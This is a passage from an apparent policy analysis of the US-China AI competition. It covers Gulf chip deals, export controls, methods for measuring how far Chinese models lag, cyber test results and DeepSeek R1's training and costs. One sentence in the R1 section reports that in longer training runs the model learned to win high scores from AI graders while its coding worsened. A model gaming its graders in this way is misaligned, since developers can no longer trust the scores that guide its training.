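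The distinction is reasonable, since a shareholder can't seize a data centre in Virginia, though investors who may fund the next round gain some influence. But the memo also shows a problem with the entente strategy, in which Amodei had imagined democracies acting together to set terms for autocracies. American companies were instead competing with each other for the autocracies' money, and each could justify taking it by pointing to the others.

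### Would the Gulf have turned to Huawei?

Supporters of the deals reply that the Gulf states were going to build data centres anyway, and would have bought Huawei's chips if the United States had refused them American ones. China, they argue, would then have gained customers, revenue and influence over the region's technology. The administration also used pressure, and Nextgov reported that the Commerce Department issued guidance in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls.

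American officials had worried for years about G42's links with Chinese companies, and the deal did get the UAE to agree to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia's chips. Amodei had proposed a similar exchange, but he had also wanted such countries to help promote democracy.

However, Huawei could not have supplied these projects in 2025 or 2026. With the same computing power per gigawatt as Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would have needed about 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half the output Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026. The full campus would have taken nearly three years of production at the 2026 rate. A large sale to the Gulf would have helped China's diplomacy, but it would also have left fewer Ascend chips for Chinese developers, who already can't get enough.

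Washington therefore had more bargaining power than the argument about Huawei implies, and could probably have asked for stricter terms, such as American ownership of all the chips. That argument will be stronger later in the decade if China solves its shortage of high-bandwidth memory and has chips to spare.

### What allies could count on

In June 2026, foreign nationals, including citizens of Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, briefly lost access to Anthropic's newest models. The strategy relies on these three countries' governments to keep chipmaking equipment from China. Seventeen months earlier, the Diffusion Rule had promised their companies almost unrestricted access to chips and model weights.

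Access to a model is easier to withdraw than a chip that has already been delivered. A chip in a British data centre keeps working if relations with Washington worsen, but a company that uses an American model over a network needs continued permission. O'Keefe had wanted members to lose their benefits if they left his agreement. A suspension based on nationality also affects loyal members, which gives them a reason to look for alternatives they can control, including open-weight models from China. Some buyers were already diversifying their suppliers. By September 2026 Humain was working with Microsoft and had also agreed to develop AI capabilities under Saudi control with the French company Mistral.

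### Whose coalition it became

The coalition changed as American export rules stopped giving allied companies the same privileges as American ones. Under the Diffusion Rule, companies from all 18 allies could apply to build large data centres in middle-tier countries, just as American companies could. The November 2026 rule introduces new licences for Malaysia and four other countries, and WilmerHale notes that it exempts only recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States. A British or Japanese company that wants to build in Malaysia therefore needs a licence that its American competitor doesn't need.

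Commercial interests shaped much of the rest. Humain needs paying tenants to justify its spending. Its first international tenant, the cloud provider Nebius, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts from late 2027. Humain has also set aside 50 megawatts of its new Nvidia capacity for an unnamed American client. Money also flows out of the Gulf. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that Gulf funds were discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

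The coalition is best described as American, with access sold to countries that can pay. Its democratic part is the older arrangement with allies over chipmaking equipment, and efforts to deny rivals advanced AI still depend on it. The United States has not offered those allies a secure share of the benefits in return, and its most visible offer went to two Gulf monarchies, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The UAE's decision to drop its AI ties with China is good evidence that access to American technology can change a government's policy, but the UAE already wanted to buy that technology and had no frontier AI programme to give up.

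## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Chips, licences and allies matter to the democratic-lead strategy because they are supposed to give the United States better models. American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind. Analysts estimate this lag by testing models, comparing the scores and converting the difference into time, and they can get quite different answers for the same models.

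### What each kind of test measures

The simplest method is to compare two models' scores on one benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap on the LiveBench benchmark at 3 per cent, down from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. If the scores are out of 100, DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so the same results show a moderate gap of 14 per cent when measured by points lost, rather than a small one of 3 per cent.

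The choice of benchmark matters even more. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models against American ones. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company released in June. The table compares some of GLM-5.2's scores, in per cent, with those of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access.

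| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 97.8 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in public software | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on known software flaws | 21.4 | 57.2 |

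Both models score close to full marks on the mathematics and science tests, so those tests can't show which is better. On PortBench and ExploitBench, the American model scores about two or three times as high as the Chinese one. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to measure every generation of models with the same set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits models from a particular era.

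Preference ratings rank models by people's votes instead of marked answers. On the rating site Arena, users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, beat the best Anthropic and OpenAI models in Arena's test of front-end coding, which means programming what a web user sees. It also finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the general text ranking, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The votes reflect what people like and can judge. A voter can see that a web page looks good, but can't easily tell which of two models would find more flaws in a browser.

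A combined index puts many benchmarks on one scale, so no single test decides the result. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. All other models get scores relative to those two. An index can still mislead if developers train for the benchmarks in it.

Government institutes can reduce that problem with tests that they keep private. CAISI (2026) combines its results with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

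probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI calculates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, and reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. In its April 2026 tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93 per cent of the time if DeepSeek's model solves it half the time. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

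CAISI belongs to the department that writes the export controls, so readers may question its neutrality, though it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. A more practical weakness is that it tests only some Chinese models, and these don't always include the best one.

### Turning points into months

An index score becomes a lag when one divides it by the speed of the frontier:

lag in months = 12 × points behind ÷ frontier growth in points per year

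The frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. When Kimi K3 came out with a score of 157.33, the best American model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with 162.48. The difference is 5.15 points:

12 × 5.15 ÷ 14 ≈ 4.4 months

Growth of 15 points a year would imply a lag of 4.1 months. Release dates give another estimate. The first American model to score at least as high as Kimi K3 was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March 2026, 133 days (4.4 months) before Kimi K3.

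The two methods agree here partly by luck, because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gives 90 per cent ranges of 154.7 to 159.7 for Kimi K3 and 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5. If the two errors are independent, the lag could be anywhere from one to eight months. The next table covers a series of models, which is more informative than one pair. Each Chinese model in it had the highest Chinese score when it came out, and the lags are calculated from Epoch AI's scores and dates.

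| Chinese model | Released | Score | Best American score at the time | Months behind, from points | Months behind, looking back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.7 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek R1, updated | May 2025 | 142.0 | 147.1 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 147.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 153.1 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
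| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 155.1 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 158.6 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 161.7 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 162.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Looking back to the first American model that passed a Chinese model's score can understate the lag, because American scores rise in jumps. That first model often passes the score by several points, and on a smooth trend American models would have passed it earlier. Small differences in score can also change the measured lag a lot. DeepSeek R1's lag is five weeks if counted from OpenAI's release of the full o1, but about four months if counted from the o1 preview, which scored four points less than R1.

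The lag in months depends on the growth rate as well as the scores. In June 2024 the best Chinese model was 4.7 points behind, slightly less than Kimi K3 was two years later. But the leading models then did not yet reason at length before answering, and Epoch AI finds that models without such reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year. At that rate, gaining 4.7 points takes about nine months.

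### From 2023 to late 2026

In Epoch AI's own series, which runs from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The longest lags came early. In May 2024 DeepSeek-V2, then the best Chinese model, still scored below OpenAI's original GPT-4 of March 2023.

The gap narrowed sharply over the following months. Measured by looking back, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was three months behind in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3 was three and a half months behind in December. R1 then narrowed the gap further. During 2025 it widened again, unevenly, reaching five to eight months in December. It stayed at about five to seven months in the first half of 2026, and Kimi K3 reduced it to just over four in July.

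CAISI found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November it rated Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones. In spring 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed American models by eight months. In July it judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

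That fall from eight months to six is weak evidence of a narrowing gap, because V4 Pro was probably not China's best model in April. It scored 149.2 on Epoch AI's scale, while Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored 151.0. On the same scale, V4 Pro trails American models by eight and a half months, almost the same as CAISI's figure. So the two organisations agree fairly well about V4 Pro, and much of their apparent disagreement about China comes from which model they picked.

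In June 2026 Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* cited two views of the gap. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, suggested that Chinese models had largely erased the American lead in quality, while David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a small gap in quality can represent months of progress. Kimi K3's index score in July was only about 3 per cent below Fable 5's, but the highest score by any model had taken more than four months to rise by that much.

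The gap has probably widened since the summer. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the same index in late November and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. Ahmed wrote that the lag could grow to nine months. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, put the lag at six and a half months.

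The LiveBench figures from October instead suggest that the gap was near a record low. LiveBench is a single benchmark with scores bunched near the top, so it is weaker evidence than an index, and only three of its top 15 models were Chinese. But the gap's widening in the few months after a strong Chinese release could also be temporary, as earlier swings were.

### Open-weight models are a different comparison

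China's lag is the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one, open or closed. Many reports confuse it with the open-weight lag, which is the gap between the best closed model and the best model from any country that anyone can download.

In July 2024, the best open-weight model was much closer to the frontier than the best Chinese model was. Meta, an American company, released the open-weight Llama 3.1 that month, and its largest version was about a month behind the frontier on Epoch AI's scale. The best Chinese model had not yet matched the original GPT-4. The gap between open-weight and Chinese models has since narrowed because Chinese companies now publish most of the strongest open-weight models, though some strong Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed.

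Epoch AI first estimated the open-weight lag at three months on average, or about 7 ECI points. For the period since January 2026, it estimates four months and 8 points, so this gap has grown slightly. At a growth rate of 14 points a year, however, 8 points would equal almost seven months. Part of the difference between four and seven months probably comes from counting back to release dates, which gives shorter lags than dividing points by the growth rate.

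Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a similar gap of 4.4 months with a different method. It used data from METR, a research group that measures the length, in hours of human work, of the tasks a model completes half the time. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that, by Mozilla's calculation, this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, around August 2027. No other series in this section shows the gap closing so steadily, and Mozilla campaigns for open models.

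The downloadable version of a model is also less useful to most people than you would expect from its score. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored about 10 points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Cyber tests

Governments watch hacking ability closely, because a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for the open models the institute had tested through most of 2025. Both models are Chinese, but the institute was comparing open-weight models with closed ones.

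The range reflects two kinds of test. In the first, models get five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the second, longer test, a model must work through a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI warned that these results don't show how quickly open models will match the large jumps made in April 2026 by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

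*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same network on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target in ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest American models did so in about 20. The institutes tested American models with some safeguards switched off, so the comparison shows what the models are capable of, not what an ordinary customer can do with them.

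The cyber gap had not closed by autumn. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, scored about as well on Epoch AI's cyber index as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

### Why the estimates disagree

Training aimed at benchmarks partly explains why estimates of the gap differ. On DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about level with American models that were two months old. CAISI added tests that DeepSeek had not reported and put the gap at eight months. V4 Pro scored 46 per cent on a partly private set of abstract puzzles, where GPT-5.5 scored 79 per cent, but both models scored 96 per cent on one mathematics contest.

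Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an issue of a newsletter on open models, says that companies across the industry, including American ones, routinely buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. It argues that GLM-5.3's scores are real but that the model is probably narrower than its American rivals. A narrow model's weaknesses lower its average score across many subjects but may not show up in a coding test.

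The size of the gap also depends on how much reliability matters. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network in one of ten attempts, while the most capable public American models completed it in six or seven. A test of whether a model can ever do the task would rate them equal, and that may be the right test for a defender worried about an attacker who can keep trying. For a business that wants the work done every time, the gap is large.

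The estimated lag depends on the date of the comparison and can change within days. When Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026, it trailed the frontier by 7.6 points, or six and a half months. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the same calculation gave a lag of more than nine months.

Most estimates also leave out models that companies have built but not released. Epoch AI dates the first publication about OpenAI's o3 to December 2024 and its release to April 2025. Counting from the earlier date would raise DeepSeek-V3.2's lag from seven and a half months to more than eleven, although the version OpenAI first described may have differed from the one it released. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, but if American companies hold theirs back for longer, perhaps for safety testing, public comparisons understate the American lead.

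### Compared with the lead the strategy needed

Aschenbrenner gave two years as an example of a healthy lead, which is 28 ECI points at the current rate of growth. If American models had led by that much in July 2026, the best Chinese model would have scored about 134, close to DeepSeek-V3 from December 2024. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3, actually scored 157. When Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, an American model had matched the best Chinese model's score more than a year earlier. By September, before Amodei's essay appeared, that lead had shrunk to about three months.

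Anthropic forecast a lead of 12 to 24 months in 2028 if governments tightened the controls, so it is too early to judge that forecast. Even a 12-month lead would require a gap of 14 points, nearly three times the gap in July. Ahmed's nine-month lead, if it comes about, would be a substantial step towards that.

Supporters of the strategy can fairly reply that each month of lead now represents a larger gap in capability. A six-month lead was about 3 points when the frontier grew by 6 points a year, and is 7 points today. For military or commercial advantage, that gap may matter more than the time. But faster progress doesn't give a developer with a six-month lead any more time to stop and check a dangerous system.

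## DeepSeek R1 and what it showed about the American lead

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests. Both are reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. OpenAI had introduced this approach with a preview of o1 in September 2024 and released the full version in December, but had not published its method. DeepSeek published R1's weights and method, and later its costs, so outsiders can see in some detail how a Chinese company caught up with a new American technique.

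### The V3 base model

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it had released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. In this design, called a mixture of experts, many layers contain many small networks, the experts, and a selector sends each token to a few of them. Training is cheaper because each token requires less computation.

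DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes other savings. To save time, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. It also scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while calculating. This overlap probably mattered more for DeepSeek than for its American rivals, because its H800s had slower links to other chips.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

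DeepSeek first made an experimental model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base version, which had learned only from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used problems whose answers a program could check. The program compared final results in mathematics with the known answers and ran code against a set of tests. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format, but did not show it how to reason.

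For each question the model wrote 16 answers. DeepSeek scored each one against the others in its group with a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO):

advantage of an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong answer gets about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of the correct answer and lowers that of the others. If three of the four answers are correct, each correct one gets only +0.6 and the wrong one gets −1.7. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from their correctness. The most useful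 questions are therefore those it answers correctly only some of the time.

An older method, proximal policy optimization, usually trains a second network of similar size to predict the reward. GRPO doesn't use this second network, which saves memory and computing power. DeepSeek also limited how much each update could change the model.

R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American mathematics contest for secondary schools, rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent during training. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common as it learned to go back over its work. But it was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one answer. DeepSeek made R1 itself in four further stages:

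1. It trained the V3 base model on a few thousand worked examples in a readable, conversational style.
2. It applied reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the resulting model answer many questions, kept about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and trained the V3 base model on all of them.
4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning, in which other AI models also scored the answers for helpfulness and safety.

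DeepSeek used those AI scorers for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps. In longer runs, the model learned to get high scores from them while its programming got worse. Programs that check answers are harder to exploit, but they work only for tasks whose answers a program can check.

### R1's scores beside o1's

DeepSeek ran the R1 tests itself but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it could not easily use o1 in mainland China. The scores are percentages.

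| Test | Task | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics contest | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in public software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3 | 61.7 |
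| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 equalled o1 in mathematics and contest programming, subjects whose answers DeepSeek could check automatically. It was well behind on factual knowledge. Newer Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 do much better.

### What the cost figures include

DeepSeek published a cost for V3 in December 2024, and a separate cost for R1 appeared with *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* in Nature in September 2025. Both figures are based on an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an H800.

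| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, final training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Preparing examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

News reports often confused the two figures. Business Today's *Can DeepSeek’s Huawei powered V4 dent Nvidia’s $5 trillion dominance?* gives about $6 million as the cost of R1, which is roughly right only if it includes the cost of V3. Çelebi (2025), in *DeepSeek releases R1 model trained for $294,000 on 512 H800 GPUs*, gives only the cost of the added training, excluding the cost of the base model R1 was built on.

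The chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 are believable. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, so V3 needed 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. Over 2,664,000 chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip, roughly a third of the H800's top speed on 16-bit numbers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas and predicted a similar total, 2.5 million hours. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* also found that the company's figures for speed and data are consistent with each other. However, all of these checks rely on the reported number of tokens, which outsiders can't verify.

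The larger problem is that the figures are incomplete. DeepSeek's V3 report excludes earlier research and test runs, and the R1 total excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which used older A100 chips. Neither figure covers salaries or the purchase of the company's chips. SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. Amodei put their cost at about $1 billion. If SemiAnalysis was right, V3's final run used 4 per cent of the company's chips for about two months. It makes no sense to compare the cost of that run with the billions that an American company spends in total.

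### The reaction

Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent after R1's release, cutting the company's market value by almost $600 billion. Many investors apparently concluded, wrongly, that developers would need fewer chips if good models were so cheap. Business Today reported that Nvidia was worth $5 trillion when DeepSeek released its next major model fifteen months later.

Many Western governments and some Asian ones barred their officials from using DeepSeek, citing data privacy. In the United States, both supporters and opponents of export controls cited R1 as evidence for their position.

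### V4 and the chips behind it

DeepSeek's later record helps to show which side was right. The company released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion for each token. DeepSeek claimed that only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it on tests of world knowledge, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. However, CAISI put V4-Pro eight months behind American models, and even within China DeepSeek had lost its lead to rivals such as Moonshot. The market reaction was mild. A Morningstar analyst quoted in Money.bg's *Година след фурора* explained that R1 had been a shock, while V4 only continued a known trend.

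Most of the news about DeepSeek's V4 concerned its chips. DeepSeek had adapted the model to run on Huawei's Ascend processors, and Huawei said its chips had done some of the training. In June, Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* a further success in using Huawei chips to refine a DeepSeek model, but added that Chinese chips were still struggling with training.

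In February 2026 a member of the Trump administration said that DeepSeek had trained its new model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are banned from sale to China. Punto Informatico's *DeepSeek ha usato le GPU Blackwell aggirando il ban* reports that the official did not explain how the government knew.

Technical evidence followed in November, when the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training, a program fills a model with random-looking numbers, and their arrangement depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Training leaves some of these numbers almost unchanged. DePue recalculated the starting values for different chips and looked for matches in the published weights. V3 matched the Hopper generation, which DeepSeek had disclosed using, while both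 versions of V4 matched Blackwell. His method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.

The evidence is strongest for the smaller version, V4-Flash. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that a real Blackwell chip reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of weights that DePue selected, 445 of them exactly, and that an H100 could not. As of 14 November, DePue's public code did not cover V4-Pro, and no outside group had fully repeated the hardware tests. A match shows only which type of chip DeepSeek used to create the starting values. The company could have moved the model to other chips for training, though it would have had little reason to. A match also does not show where the chips were, so DeepSeek may have rented them abroad. Huawei's claim could also be true, since a company can do the main training on Nvidia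 chips and later refinement on Ascend.

### Had export controls failed?

People who thought the controls had failed could point to a near-frontier model from China, which the United States was trying to hold back. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3 to argue that even the most effective hardware controls can't completely stop such progress.

V3 is a poor test of effective controls, however, because the first rule let Nvidia sell China the H800, which calculates as fast as an H100. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei thought much of DeepSeek's stock consisted of chips that Nvidia had shipped before a ban or that were still legal, such as the H20. He wrote that any H100s must have been smuggled, though Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied fully with the rules. R1 therefore shows that the first version of the controls was badly designed, but it is little evidence of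 what a stricter version would have done.

DeepSeek blamed the controls for its difficulties. In 2024 its chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In December 2025 DeepSeek still called computing power its main constraint. The company had an interest in saying so because it wanted more chips, but its failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei's hardware suggests that the shortage was real.

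If R1 depended on older chips, DeepSeek should have fallen further behind as those chips aged, and it did. By index score, its lag grew from two and a half months for R1 to eight and a half for V4-Pro. DePue estimates that V4-Pro's training used 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, which is roughly two and a half to four and a half times the computing used to train V3. At the growth rate McGuire calculated, the computing used in frontier training runs grew about sevenfold over the same 16 months. DePue's estimate is rough, with a full range of 750 to 6,000 chips.

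A shortage can't be the whole explanation, because Moonshot faced the same American rules and did better. DePue's estimate for Kimi K3, 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips, is only slightly higher than his estimate for V4-Pro, yet K3 was little more than four months behind the frontier. If he is right about the hardware, these 2026 models are much better evidence than R1 that chips got past the controls. In January 2025, DeepSeek could still have done everything it disclosed with chips it had bought legally.

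### Amodei's cost curve

Amodei's essay appeared about a week after R1. He argued that V3 was a normal step in a steady fall in costs, and that cheaper training made controls more important. By his estimate, better methods and hardware cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance to about a quarter each year. He also judged V3 to be weaker than the best American models of the previous year, by an amount equal to a factor of two in training cost. The two factors together give the saving that he would have expected:

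4 × 2 = 8

Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that means $30 million, DeepSeek-V3 cost about a fifth as much, a smaller saving than the trend in falling training costs predicts.

The result depends on Amodei's guesses. In 2020 his team had estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. With that figure, the expected saving is only a factor of 1.68 × 2, or about 3.4, and V3 is ahead of the trend. Amodei thought progress had sped up since then, and the 2020 estimate also leaves out better hardware.

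A comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 gives him some support. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that the largest version took 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours to train, about 11 times V3's total. That version uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token, which is also about 11 times the 37 billion that V3 uses. Mixture of experts, an idea already several years old, therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference in hours. DeepSeek's achievement was to make it work well on a very large scale.

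Amodei argued for export controls on the grounds that companies spend the savings from efficiency gains on better models, and that the developer with more chips gains more from every new method, whoever invents it. Nvidia's sales since then support his claim about spending.

He expected the close race in reasoning models to end soon. He argued that reinforcement learning was so new that raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million brought large gains, so several companies could afford to compete. He expected followers to fall behind once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions. Chinese models did fall further behind during 2025, but Kimi K3 narrowed the gap again, so the race stayed closer than he had expected.

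Amodei also predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both countries would have such systems; otherwise, the United States and its allies would have them alone, at least for a time. He thought well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting enough, because smugglers can hide $1 billion in trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. He may have underestimated the smugglers, since the computing power they moved, by Epoch AI's median estimate, would be worth about $25 billion at the price of an H200 in China in late 2025. Chinese companies together probably now have the equivalent of over three million H100s, counting smuggled and rented ones, but no single developer has close to a million. The period Amodei forecast runs to the end of 2027.

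### American outputs

In January 2025, OpenAI researchers reportedly believed that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which acknowledges in its R1 paper that V3's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. The company says it did not include these answers on purpose.

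These answers may have made V3 a better starting point, but nobody has measured by how much. They are unlikely to explain R1's reasoning ability, because R1-Zero improved by trying problems and having a program check the results. o1 also hid its full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply collect it.

The accusations grew more serious in 2026. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had used distillation to copy abilities from Claude. In April, the White House accused China of taking American AI companies' intellectual property on an industrial scale. If true, these accusations help explain why later Chinese models stayed close to American ones, but they do not show how DeepSeek made R1.

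### A method that others could repeat

The remaining explanation is that reasoning was easy to reproduce once OpenAI had shown that it worked. DeepSeek released R1 four months after the o1 preview, and the training it added to V3 took only 5 per cent as many chip-hours as V3 itself. Amodei wrote that R1 "essentially replicates" o1 and was much less interesting as engineering than V3. The reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, another Chinese model, was also cheap, at $530,000 for three weeks on 512 H800s, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

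Some readers thought Amodei was unfair to DeepSeek. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong copy of his essay, asked whether he was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, which the team behind the ARC-AGI benchmark considered more important than R1. The objection has some force, because OpenAI had not published its method and DeepSeek had to find one itself. Members of DeepSeek's team had already described GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, in 2024. One researcher told Scientific American that almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models may have drawn on R1 in some way.

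Still, this explanation fits the later record best, because several Chinese companies soon built reasoning models of their own. It also reveals a gap in Aschenbrenner's plan to protect the American lead in algorithms through better security. DeepSeek did not need to steal the method behind o1, because OpenAI could not sell the model without showing every competitor that long reasoning gave much better answers.

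## Why followers catch up and how long a lead lasts

DeepSeek released R1 only four months after the o1 preview, and much of what helped it would help any developer in second place. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this drafting, comparing such companies to cyclists who ride close behind a leader to face less wind. Distillation is the best-known form. Followers also learn from the leader's example and from published research, and benefit from falling costs. Some may gain from former employees or spies.

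### What followers gain from the leader

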